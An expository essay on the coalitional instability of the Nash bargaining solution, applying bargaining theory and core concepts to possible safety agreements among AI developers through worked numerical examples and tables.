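# Coalitional instability of the Nash bargaining solution and cooperation among AI developers

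## Bargains among several AI developers, and how a group can break one

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule for picking one compromise among parties who want different things. The mathematician John Nash proposed it in 1950 for two people, and economists have since extended it to any number. In the standard model, either everyone accepts the compromise or everyone gets what they would have had with no deal. But when there are three or more parties, some of them can make a separate deal among themselves. If every member of that group would do better under that deal than under the compromise, the compromise is coalitionally unstable.

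Companies that build advanced AI could face this problem if they tried to agree on safety. In a safety compromise, each developer gives up some speed, money or aims of its own in return for restraint by the others. One company might delay a model, another might pay for testing that benefits everyone, and a third might accept limits on what its systems are for. One form of compromise is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Pacing had wide support in the industry by September 2026, but the Associated Press reporters Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that industry leaders' proposals depend on mutual collaboration. Employees of the same companies had written in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

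### Why a safety compromise is a bargain

AI developers may have different priorities. One may care most about revenue, another about keeping up with the leading developers, and another about preventing a particular kind of accident. These differences are partly helpful because they leave room for trade. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, illustrated this with two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap goods but have no money. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, while Bill's book is worth 4 to Jack and 2 to Bill. In the swap that Nash's rule selects, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each by his own valuation.

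Many other swaps would also have left both men better off, but the men would have ranked those swaps differently. Torges describes the same problem among AI developers in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article for the Center on Long-Term Risk about preventing destructive conflict between different developers' AI systems. Developers could build separate systems with compatible features or one joint system, but neither choice settles who gets what. Each set of compatible features suits some developers better than others, and the partners in a joint system would still have to decide how to weigh their separate goals or divide the equity.

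Torges compares the developers to two friends who would rather go to a concert together than alone, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Both want an agreement but can still fail to reach one. Torges sees a reason for hope in the developers' ignorance. They know fairly well that conflict would be bad but much less about whom a given arrangement would favour, so they have less to fight over than better-informed successors would.

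### The terms

A payoff vector, or division, lists how much each party gets from an outcome, by its own values. The feasible set contains all the payoff vectors the parties could bring about together. The disagreement point is the payoff vector they get if they reach no agreement. For AI developers, it might come from an all-out race or from something milder, in which each developer takes the precautions that are in its own interest. The conclusions depend a good deal on which of these one assumes. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.

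A coalition is any subset of the parties that acts together, and the full coalition contains all of them. A coalition blocks a division if it can secure strictly more for every member by leaving. Under this ordinary test, a group that could only match its present payoffs has no reason to leave. The core is the set of feasible divisions that no coalition can block, and a division in the core is stable. Economists sometimes use a looser test, under which a coalition blocks if some members gain and none loses.

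It is easiest to check whether a coalition can block a division when payoffs are transferable, meaning that the parties can pass value to one another one for one, as with money. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, a survey of the field, explains that each coalition can then be described by a single number, the total its members can make and split as they like. The coalition blocks a division exactly when its members' payoffs under that division add up to less than this total. Without free transfers, one has to compare whole lists of payoffs, since a large gain for one member may do nothing for another. Some of what AI developers care about, such as computing time or a share of testing costs, can be transferred like money, but other things probably cannot. For example, a company whose main worry is losing control of AI may not accept any sum in exchange for a higher risk of that happening.

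### One developer cheating, several developers leaving

People who worry about AI agreements usually worry that a developer will sign one and then quietly keep going while the others slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a closely related worry. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from a full stop to a full race, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm may reason that if it slows down, its rival will press ahead, and Fudenberg and Koh work out when firms will hold back anyway.

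With only two firms, the only coalition smaller than the full one is a single firm. A third developer adds the danger that two of the three will leave together and keep a deal with each other. They can do this without deceiving anyone, by announcing that the wider agreement no longer suits them and publishing the terms of the new one. Inspections that catch cheating would not stop them, and may even help them by letting each check on the other.

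Game theory has different tools for studying the danger that one party abandons a bargain alone and the danger that a group abandons it together. *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, compares the two. In a Nash equilibrium, no individual can do better by changing course alone, while in a stable division, no coalition can do better by changing course together. Nash equilibrium is a separate idea from the Nash bargaining solution, though the same person invented both. The theory of coalitions assumes that the members of a group can make binding agreements with one another, whereas the study of individual moves allows only agreements that each party finds it worthwhile to keep. This difference matters for AI developers because two that wanted to break away together would also have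 to trust each other. If they could not, they might never break away, even if both would gain in theory.

### Three developers, two of them close

Suppose that three developers can share a total of 1 if all of them agree. Developers 1 and 2 can make 0.8 without developer 3. Every other group, including each developer alone, makes 0. Payoffs are transferable. For example, developers 1 and 2 might build similar systems, so that safety work by either helps both, while developer 3's systems are different enough that its work helps them less.

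Each developer's disagreement payoff is 0, so the Nash solution maximises the product of three payoffs that add up to 1. The product is largest when each payoff is 1/3. No developer would abandon this division on its own, because it would then get 0 instead of 1/3, so the division would pass a test that considered only individual defection.

Under the equal split, however, developers 1 and 2 together get only 2/3 of the total, and they can make 0.8 on their own. If they leave and take 0.4 each, both are better off, so they block the split. Developer 3 drops from 1/3 to nothing. The three now produce 0.8 instead of 1, so the break-up destroys a fifth of the value.

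The Nash solution depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point, so it does not depend on the 0.8 that two of the three developers could make together. Each developer would still get 1/3 if the pair could make 0.1 or 0.95. This equal split is stable unless the pair can make more than 2/3, in which case the pair blocks it.

Developers 1 and 2 will stay in the bargain only if they get at least 0.8 between them, which leaves at most 0.2 for developer 3.

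| Division (developers 1, 2, 3) | Total for developers 1 and 2 | Does the pair block it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.80 | No |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.80 | No |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.00 | No |

The division (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) is stable. Developers 1 and 2 could make 0.8 by leaving, but they already get that much, so leaving could not raise both their payoffs. No other group could make anything by leaving. Developer 3 gets less than an equal share but keeps 0.2 that it would lose if the other two left. The last row is also stable, although developer 3 gets nothing for joining. Stability means only that no group can make all its members better off by leaving, so a stable division can still be unfair.

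The Nash solution can also be stable against groups leaving. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of a partnership that earns 135. Mary, the senior partner, could earn 50 alone, and Peter and Paul, the juniors, could earn 10 each. Mary and either junior could earn 90 together, and the two juniors could earn 25. The Nash solution divides the surplus over their separate earnings, which is 65, equally, so Mary gets about 71.7 and each junior about 31.7. Mary and one junior then get about 103 between them, compared with the 90 they could earn as a pair, and the two juniors get about 63, compared with 25. No one can gain by leaving, alone or in a pair. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, discuss a variant of the close-pair example in which every pair can make 0.8 and no division is stable.

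The close-pair example assumes that the pair makes 0.8 whatever developer 3 does next. This simplification matters a great deal for AI, because a real developer left out of an agreement might race ahead and expose everyone to more risk, or it might slow down anyway for its own reasons. The pair's expected gain from leaving therefore depends on its response assumption, which is what it expects the developer left behind to do.

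### Where the question comes from

Nash's 1950 paper deals with two highly rational people who have equal bargaining skill and know each other's tastes. Nash didn't need to consider splinter groups because neither person has anyone else to form one with. His rule extends easily to more parties, but according to Vohra and Ray, the applied work built on it still considered only what individuals could get by walking away alone.

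The core developed separately. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth described traders who could withdraw from a market that left them dissatisfied and trade among themselves. The mathematicians Donald Gillies and Lloyd Shapley brought the idea into game theory in the 1950s. Scholars disagree about who came first. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, credits Gillies with the first explicit definition, while Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues for a paper that Shapley wrote in 1955. Aumann extended the core to cases where the parties cannot simply pay one another, as will often be true of AI developers.

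*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), first written in 2018, brought the two traditions together. It concerns agents in parts of the universe so far apart that they can never communicate or affect one another. If two such agents reason alike, each may treat its own choice to cooperate as evidence that the other will cooperate too. They still need a compromise to cooperate on, and each has to work out alone which one the others would pick. Treutlein suggests that they might settle on the Nash solution, because it follows from principles that many agents could find plausible.

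Treutlein then objects that a bargaining model allows only full agreement or complete failure, whereas these agents could cooperate with some of the others and ignore the rest. In one of the report's examples, with three players, the Nash solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67. Players 1 and 2 can guarantee themselves 5 each by cooperating only with each other. The Nash solution gives them less because they can do a lot for player 3, who can do little for them.

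Applying Treutlein's report to AI companies extends it beyond its subject. The definitions and arithmetic hold for any set of parties with known payoffs, but companies can talk, sign contracts and inspect one another, which Treutlein's agents cannot. Companies also compete for the same customers and share the same risks, so what one gains from a rival's restraint may depend on what all the others are doing. Many of Treutlein's results assume that each party's contribution to the others can be counted separately, which is doubtful for companies in a race.

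To apply the idea to AI developers, one has to set up the bargain, compute its Nash solution, test that solution against every group that might leave, and check whether any stable division exists. Models of AI races help show what a developer could gain by leaving on its own and what several could gain by leaving together. If the Nash solution is unstable, the developers can choose a different division or write terms that make leaving less profitable. These steps should come before examining the agreements that AI developers have actually made and asking how much the analysis can establish about them.

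## Setting up the bargaining problem and computing the Nash solution

The first step in computing a Nash solution for AI developers is to list the parties and their options. A developer might build at full speed, delay a model, or pay for safety tests that its rivals can also use. The next step is to score every combination of options by each party's own values. Three developers with three options each can produce 27 combinations, each needing three scores.

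The job is smaller if payoffs are additively separable, meaning that each party's payoff is a sum of contributions, one from each party's action. We then only need to score the nine options one at a time and add the results, though companies in a race may not fit this assumption.

The scores must measure how strongly a party prefers one outcome to another, and Nash used gambles to do this. Suppose a developer gives no deal a score of 0 and the best possible deal a score of 100. If it would be equally happy with a middling deal or a gamble with a 60% chance of the best deal and a 40% chance of no deal, the middling deal scores 60. The choice of 0 and 100 is arbitrary, so a 10-point gain for one developer can't be compared with a 10-point gain for another.

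The scores of all the combinations give the corners of the feasible set. The parties can also reach the divisions in between, by drawing lots or sometimes by splitting their time or money between options. This leaves a set with no dents in it, which guarantees that a single division maximises the product of gains. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the payoffs under a division and d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the disagreement payoffs, the Nash solution is the feasible division that makes

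(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × (x₃ − d₃)

as large as possible while leaving nobody below their disagreement payoff. The product is zero if any party gains nothing. A small change that helps one party and hurts another raises the product if the first party's gain grows by a larger percentage than the second party's gain shrinks.

### Nash's axioms

Nash wrote down conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and proved that only maximising the product meets them all. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), a seminar held when Nash received the economics prize, lists four such conditions.

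| Axiom | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | No other feasible division is better for everyone | Leaving gains unused |
| Independence of scale | Restating one party's scores in other units does not change the deal | Adding up or equalising raw scores |
| Symmetry | Parties in interchangeable positions gain equally | Favouring a party because of who it is |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing options that the parties did not choose does not change the deal | Letting rejected options influence the outcome |

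Nash's proof for two people begins by rescaling the scores so that the division with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. No feasible division can then have gains that total more than 2, because moving slightly towards it from (1, 1) would raise the product. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one edge along the line where the gains total 2. If everything in the square were feasible, efficiency and symmetry would require the solution to be (1, 1). Going back to the real feasible set removes only options that were not chosen, so (1, 1) remains the solution.

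Nash described symmetry as equality of bargaining skill. Dropping that axiom gives a family of rules that raise each party's gain to a different power before multiplying the gains, so some parties count for more. AI developers who used such a rule would first have to agree on the powers.

For bargaining among more than two parties, Lensberg proposed an alternative to the independence axiom in 1988, which Treutlein finds very appealing. It requires that if some parties' payoffs are fixed and the others renegotiate what is left, the others arrive at the same payoffs as before. The Nash solution satisfies this axiom. The axiom doesn't protect against splinter groups, because the parties who renegotiate must still deliver everything that the compromise promised to the rest, while a group that leaves the bargain has no such duty.

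Models of haggling give the Nash solution some further support. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two people take turns making offers. If each refusal carries a small chance of ending the talks, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as that chance shrinks. The support is weaker for three or more parties. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) points out that no model of negotiation among many players has become standard.

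### What happens without a deal

The Nash solution gives more to a party with a better fallback, so the choice of disagreement point partly determines how much each party gets. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two states that might sign a treaty on AI. A state far ahead may prefer to keep racing rather than accept equal terms. The other state could then offer it concessions. But even a state with an 80% chance of winning the race might gain from an equal treaty, under plausible assumptions about the value of winning and the risk of catastrophe.

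One natural disagreement point is a Nash equilibrium, where each party pursues its own aims given what the others are doing. There may be more than one. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), one version of the model has two developers who are each either always safe or always unsafe. If an unsafe developer's chance of losing everything is below about 51.5%, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, both being safe is also an equilibrium. At a risk of 70%, the payoff is 59 each if both are safe and about 20 each if both are unsafe. Developers who expect both to be safe without an agreement therefore have much less to gain from one than developers who expect both to be unsafe.

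Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, proposed a different disagreement point, the threat point, for cases where threats matter. Each party commits to what it will do if the talks fail, choosing this threat to get a better deal if they succeed. The threat point is the outcome of carrying out the threats when no party could get a better deal by changing only its own. Harsanyi explained at the 1994 seminar that the theory assumes the parties can make binding threats.

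Treutlein gives a two-player example in which the threat point makes one player worse off than they would be with no deal and no threats. Each cell in this table gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses X | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Player 1 chooses Y | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If both pursue their own aims, player 1 chooses Y and player 2 chooses B, so each gets 3. With (3, 3) as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is (4, 4). But player 2 could threaten to choose C if the talks fail. Carrying out the threat would reduce player 2's payoff by only 1, while player 1's would fall from 3 to −3.

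With (−3, 2) as the disagreement point, the product of gains is largest when the players choose X and A a quarter of the time and X and B the rest. Treutlein reports this solution as (5.5, 2.75), but these figures are gains over the disagreement point. The payoffs are 2.5 for player 1 and 4.75 for player 2. Player 1 therefore gets less than the 3 it would have got if both players had pursued their own aims.

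Treutlein doubts that the threat point suits bargains between people, who often cannot commit to carrying out a threat, and adds that rational parties should perhaps refuse to give in to coercion. Similar doubts apply to AI developers, because a company that raced recklessly would also endanger itself, so its rivals might not believe a threat to do so.

### Three developers with three options each

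The earlier three-player example from Treutlein shows the whole calculation. The players stand for AI developers, and the numbers are invented. Each cell lists what one developer's action contributes to developers 1, 2 and 3, in that order. Payoffs are additively separable, so each developer's total is the sum of three contributions, one from each developer's action.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
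|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Developer 2 | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Developer 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

Option 1 benefits only the developer that chooses it. For developers 1 and 2, option 2 might be safety work that suits both their systems, and option 3 might be more general work that helps all three developers. Developer 3 can help the others only a little, and it loses a lot by doing so.

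Without a deal, each developer chooses option 1, so the disagreement point is (3, 3, 3). This is also the threat point, because option 1 already gives the other developers nothing and no developer can hurt them more.

If developer 1 or developer 2 moves from option 1 to option 2, it loses 0.5 and the other gains 2.5. Developer 3 would have to give up 3 to provide the others with 0.5 each, so the best compromise leaves it on option 1. We still have to determine how developers 1 and 2 should split their effort between options 2 and 3.

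Let q be the share of their effort that developers 1 and 2 put into option 3. If q is 0, developers 1 and 2 get 5 each and developer 3 gets 3. Moving all of their effort to option 3 would lower their payoffs by 1 each and raise developer 3's by 4. The payoffs are therefore 5 − q, 5 − q and 3 + 4q. Subtracting the disagreement payoff of 3 from each gives gains of 2 − q, 2 − q and 4q, so the Nash solution maximises (2 − q)² × 4q.

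| q | Payoffs (developers 1, 2, 3) | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 5, 3 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 4.67, 4.67, 4.33 | 3.70 |
| 2/3 | 4.33, 4.33, 5.67 | 4.74 |
| 1 | 4, 4, 7 | 4 |

The slope of the product is 4(2 − q)(2 − 3q), which reaches zero at q = 2/3. The Nash solution is therefore about (4.33, 4.33, 5.67). The developers could split the effort in several ways, because only their average effort matters. For example, developer 1 could put all its effort into option 3 and developer 2 a third of its effort. Treutlein notes that having to choose among such splits could cause trouble for parties who cannot communicate, but companies could write the split into their agreement.

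Developer 3 gains about 2.67, twice as much as either of the others, although it does what it would have done without a deal. One reason is that developers 1 and 2 lose little with each step towards option 3 compared with what developer 3 gains. The other is that, as in the close-pair example, the formula leaves out what two developers could achieve without the third. The division (5, 5, 3) has a product of zero, the same as no deal, although developers 1 and 2 can reach it without developer 3 and would both prefer it to the Nash solution.

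### A rival to the Nash solution

One might expect a different rule to treat the first two developers better. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposed the best-known alternative in response to a complaint about Nash's independence axiom. According to Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, this is the only one of Nash's four axioms that has drawn much criticism. Critics think that a party's rejected options should sometimes affect what it gets.

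Suppose two parties each get 0 without a deal. They can agree on 0.75 each, or on 1 for one party and 0 for the other, or on any mixture of these. The Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). Now suppose a new option gives party 1 a payoff of 1 and party 2 a payoff of 0.7. Whatever party 1 gets, party 2 can now get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), so party 2 ends up with less even though its options have improved.

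Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the independence axiom with one that forbids this. Under their solution, each party receives the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. In the new situation, both parties would get about 0.77.

For the three developers, the answer depends on how a party's largest possible gain is defined. If only divisions that leave nobody below the disagreement point of 3 count, developers 1 and 2 could each get at most 5.4 and developer 3 at most 7, so their largest possible gains are 2.4, 2.4 and 4. The solution gives each developer about 59% of its largest gain, which makes the payoffs about (4.41, 4.41, 5.35). Treutlein's definition also counts divisions that leave someone below the disagreement point, which makes the payoffs (4.5, 4.5, 5). Under both definitions, developer 3 still gains the most, and developers 1 and 2 still get less than the 5 each that they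 could get as a pair.

Treutlein prefers the Nash solution to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, partly because the latter's many-party axioms seem more contrived and partly because of how the two treat parties with identical aims. Suppose two of three parties want the same thing, and the three have a fixed surplus to divide between that shared aim and the third party's aim. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each aim half, as if the first two were a single party, while the Nash solution gives the shared aim two thirds. It is debatable whether this is an advantage for AI agreements, because under the Nash solution a company might increase the influence of its aims by bringing in another signatory that shares them.

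### One weighted sum for everyone

An efficient compromise can also be expressed as a shared instruction. The parties assign a weight to each party's payoff, and each party then chooses the action that maximizes the weighted total. For the Nash solution in the example, the weights are 2, 2 and 1. Developer 1 adds 2 × 3 = 6 to the weighted total by choosing option 1. Options 2 and 3 each add 10, so developers 1 and 2 can mix them. Developer 3 adds 3 by choosing option 1 and 2 by choosing any other option, so it chooses option 1.

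The weights in a Nash solution are inversely proportional to the gains. Developer 3 gains twice as much as the others, so its payoff gets half the weight. No other combination of options produces a larger total under these weights, which confirms that the calculation did not miss a better solution.

Every efficient compromise has such weights because the feasible set is convex. At any efficient point, some flat surface touches the set without cutting into it, and the slope of this surface gives the weights.

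It matters that everyone uses the same weights, because different weights can lead to waste. Suppose company A can give up 1 unit of what X wants to produce 3 units of what Y wants, while company B can exchange the two one for one. If A gives up 1 unit for X to produce 3 for Y, and B gives up 2 for Y to produce 2 for X, then X and Y each end up with 1 more, so the original arrangement was wasteful. Treutlein proves that this waste always occurs when parties with additively separable payoffs follow different weights, if each party's options vary smoothly. When options are discrete, slightly different weights can lead to the same choices.

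It is safer to choose the division by bargaining and work out the weights from it than to start with weights that look neutral, such as those that rescale everyone's scores to have the same spread. Treutlein gives a two-player example of how neutral-looking weights can go wrong. Both players get 0 if they pursue their own aims, and their scores already have the same spread. The largest total comes from an outcome that gives player 1 a payoff of −1 and player 2 a payoff of 3, so player 1 would be better off refusing.

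### When the developers disagree about the facts

Fixed weights work if the parties have the same beliefs about what will happen, but AI developers often do not. In discussing this problem, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) noted that developers disagree widely about how hard it is to align AI systems, that is, to make them pursue the intended goals.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studies two parties who jointly build a machine to act for them. The parties have different beliefs and know each other's beliefs. Critch proves that a machine following an efficient plan must use each party's own beliefs to evaluate that party's interests, and must give more weight over time to the party whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observed. A party's weight at any moment is its starting weight multiplied by the probability it assigned to the observations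 so far.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a cake. Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each gets 20 if they agree to split the cake whatever its colour, but expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 if they agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green.

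If the cake turns out to be red, Alice gets all of it because her weight, which started equal to Bob's, becomes nine times his. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20. No fixed weights can produce this plan. If Alice and Bob had agreed on how likely each colour was, seeing the colour would have multiplied both weights by the same factor and left their ratio unchanged.

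Critch and Russell think that contracts could settle bets of this kind openly. Two AI developers who disagree about whether a planned test will find dangerous behaviour in a new model could agree in advance to a long pause if it does and a quick release if it doesn't. The cautious developer expects the pause and the confident one expects the release, so both may prefer this plan to a fixed delay of medium length. To include such plans in the Nash calculation, one adds them to the options and has each developer score them by its own beliefs.

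Critch's theorem does not determine the starting weights. A plan that serves one party and ignores the other can also be efficient, and the theorem does not include what the parties would get without a deal. Critch also warns that a party may exaggerate its fallback to win better terms, or misreport its beliefs. Both developers expect to gain when they sign, but one loses the bet when the evidence arrives and may then prefer to leave. Critch and Russell note that the contract helps only if the parties remain willing to uphold it at that point.

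## Testing whether a group would do better by leaving

To test whether a compromise among AI developers is stable, we check every group that might leave. We compare what each group's members could secure by acting together with what the compromise gives them. A group blocks the compromise only if some joint plan gives every member strictly more.

With n developers, there are 2ⁿ − 2 groups to check. Each developer is either in or out, and we can skip the empty group and the full coalition, which can't make all its members better off than an efficient compromise does. That leaves 6 groups for three developers, 30 for five, and 1,022 for ten.

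In the three-developer example from Treutlein, the Nash solution gives developers 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and developer 3 about 5.67. A developer that leaves alone can secure only 3, by choosing the option that benefits nobody else, so no developer would gain by leaving alone. Developers 1 and 3 can't both gain by leaving together either. Developer 3 would need more than 5.67, but it can get at most 5, with 3 from its own choice and 2 from developer 1's. The same is true of developers 2 and 3.

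The remaining group is developers 1 and 2, which get 5 each if both choose option 2. Developer 3's action adds either nothing or 0.5 to each of these payoffs, so both are guaranteed at least 5. Each gains at least 0.67 by leaving, so they block the compromise.

Developers 1 and 2 don't have to predict what developer 3 will do, because in this example nothing it does can hurt them. When outsiders can hurt or help the group that leaves, whether the group would do better by leaving can depend on how we assume the outsiders will respond.

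### What the leavers expect from the others

Economists have proposed several response assumptions, and each produces its own version of the core.

| Response assumption | What the leavers expect | What this could mean among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case (alpha-core) | The others do whatever hurts the leavers most | The others race to punish the leavers, even at great risk to themselves |
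| Worst efficient response | The others choose the plan that is worst for the leavers among those that are efficient for some group | The others form alliances that ignore the leavers' interests but waste nothing on hurting them |
| Nash response (gamma-core) | The others stop cooperating and each pursues its own aims | The agreement collapses, and each remaining developer chooses its own speed and precautions |
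| The others stay together (delta-core) | The others keep cooperating with one another | The remaining developers keep a smaller agreement and adjust its terms |
| Step-by-step prediction | The others form groups that would last | The leavers work out which alliances would hold after they left |

A cartel example from Vohra and Ray shows how much the choice can matter. Three firms with equal costs sell the same product. With units chosen to give round numbers, they earn 36 if they act as one firm, or 12 each. Suppose one firm leaves. In the worst case, the other two flood the market until the price falls to cost, and the leaver earns nothing. If they split up and all three firms compete, each earns 9. If they stay together, they earn 16 between them and the leaver earns 16. A firm therefore blocks the equal split only if it expects the other two to stay together.

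The other two firms would not stay together, because they would earn 8 each as a pair and 9 each by competing separately. A firm that foresees this expects 9 from leaving, so it stays in the cartel. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) describes a similar contrast in another game among firms. Some division is always stable if those who leave expect the others to split up, but with enough firms, no division is stable if they expect the others to stay together.

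The worst-case assumption goes back to Robert Aumann's work in 1959. *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games* (Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi, 2024) describes it this way: the leavers choose a plan, and the others then choose the most damaging reply. In a variant called the beta-core, the others commit first and the leavers can adapt, so the leavers do at least as well as when they choose first.

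Many economists think it is too pessimistic to assume that the parties left behind will respond in the most damaging way. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, see no reason why those parties should be so "bloodthirsty". Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, add that the most damaging response may also hurt those who make it. They cite a model of acid rain in which the worst-case core contains every efficient outcome, so the test rules out none of them.

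Treutlein offers a milder version that excludes outright threats. It assumes that each party left behind contributes as little to each leaver as it would under any plan that is efficient for some group it could belong to, including itself alone. This works only when payoffs are additively separable. It can still be too pessimistic, because the smallest contributions to two different leavers may come from plans that cannot both be carried out.

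Chander and Tulkens proposed the Nash response for pollution treaties, in which the leavers act as a single party, everyone else acts alone, and each does the best it can given what the rest are doing. Chander and Tulkens regard this as somewhat pessimistic, because any cooperation among the remaining countries would reduce pollution and so help the leavers.

However, *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander, 2003) notes that when cooperation within a group harms outsiders, the pessimistic assumption is that the others stay together. Cooperation among AI developers could help or harm those who leave. If the remaining developers slow down together, the leavers face less risk and weaker competition, but if they pool researchers and computing power, the leavers face a stronger rival. Assuming that the others will split up is therefore pessimistic for an agreement to slow down and optimistic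 for a research alliance.

The size of the departing party may also matter. *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* (Chander and Tulkens, 2006) suggests that the remaining countries could reasonably tolerate a minor country's exit. If an important country left, they would lose so much that threatening to abandon the treaty would make more sense. By the same reasoning, an AI agreement might survive the loss of a small developer but could end if a leading one left.

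### Predicting the responses step by step

Ray and Vohra try to derive how others would respond to a group leaving, instead of assuming it. They imagine everyone starting in one negotiating room. A group may leave for a room of its own but can't come back. People in the same room can make binding agreements, while different rooms act independently. Before leaving, a group has to consider whether it would then break up and whether those left behind would.

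To find the answers, one works backwards, first computing what happens if all the parties act alone. That shows whether a pair would hold together while everyone else acts alone, which in turn helps to show whether larger groups would hold. In the cartel example, the firm thinking of leaving uses this method to discover that the remaining pair wouldn't last.

This method assumes that groups can split but never merge. Chander objects that if groups could merge again, the parties left behind might split up on purpose, accepting a temporary loss because they expect the collapse to bring everyone back to the full agreement. That expectation could make their threat to split up believable. For AI developers, the prediction therefore depends partly on whether a company that leaves can later rejoin and on how much damage a temporary race would do.

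### The worst-case core is the largest

A division that passes the test under the Nash response also passes it in the worst case. If a group blocks a division in the worst case, it has a plan that gives every member more than the division does, whatever the others do. The group can therefore use the same plan to block the division under the Nash response, or under any other assumption about what the others do, as long as it remains free to carry out the plan.

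Treutlein proves this for additively separable payoffs, where the argument can be checked one leaver at a time. A leaver's payoff is the sum of what the group's plan gives it and what each outsider contributes. A worst-case guarantee must hold even when each outsider contributes as little as possible, and no other assumption can make those contributions smaller. Chakrabarti and colleagues report that in games where the outsiders always have exactly one equilibrium response, the gamma-core lies inside the beta-core, which lies inside the alpha-core.

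It therefore makes sense to run the worst-case test first. If a group blocks the compromise in the worst case, it will also block it under the milder assumptions. In the three-developer example, developers 1 and 2 can secure 5 each in the worst case, so the Nash solution lies outside all of these cores. If no group blocks in the worst case, we learn much less, since the leavers may have good reason to expect something better.

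Step-by-step prediction doesn't fit into this ranking, because it also restricts what the leavers can do. In the variant of the close-pair example where every pair can make 0.8, no division passes the ordinary test. But (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) passes Vohra and Ray's test, which assumes that any pair that leaves will split its 0.8 equally, as the Nash solution prescribes. Developer 3 would like to leave with developer 1, but developer 1 already has 0.4 and would gain nothing. In the ordinary test, developer 3 could persuade developer 1 to leave by offering it 0.5 and keeping 0.3.

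### A shortcut when payoffs are transferable

If the developers can pay one another, the Nash solution is much quicker to test. Let G be the total gain from full agreement, relative to the disagreement point. As in the close-pair example, the product of gains is largest when the gains are equal, so each of the n developers gains G/n and a group of k developers gains kG/n. The group blocks if it can secure a total gain larger than kG/n.

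When the Nash solution divides the total gain equally among n developers, it is stable only if no group of k developers can secure more than k/n of that gain by leaving. For example, if five developers share a total gain of 10, each gains 2. The solution is then stable only if one developer can secure no more than 2 by leaving, a group of two no more than 4, a group of three no more than 6, and a group of four no more than 8.

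| Developers in the group | Number of such groups | The group blocks if it can secure a gain above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |

If three of the five can secure a gain of 7, for example, they can take 2.33 each instead of 2. Groups of the same size have the same limit, so checking the most productive group of each size is enough.

Equivalently, the developers outside any group must add at least their proportionate share of the gain. Three developers will accept the Nash solution only if bringing in the other two adds at least 4 of the 10. A group is likely to do better by leaving when a few developers could achieve most of the benefit themselves and the rest would mainly receive it. In Vohra and Ray's model of a research race, two of the three firms object to an equal split once pooling their research lets them expect more than two thirds of the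 prize.

If the developers agree to give some parties more bargaining weight than others, each party's share of the gain equals its share of the total weight. A group then blocks if it can secure more than its members' combined share.

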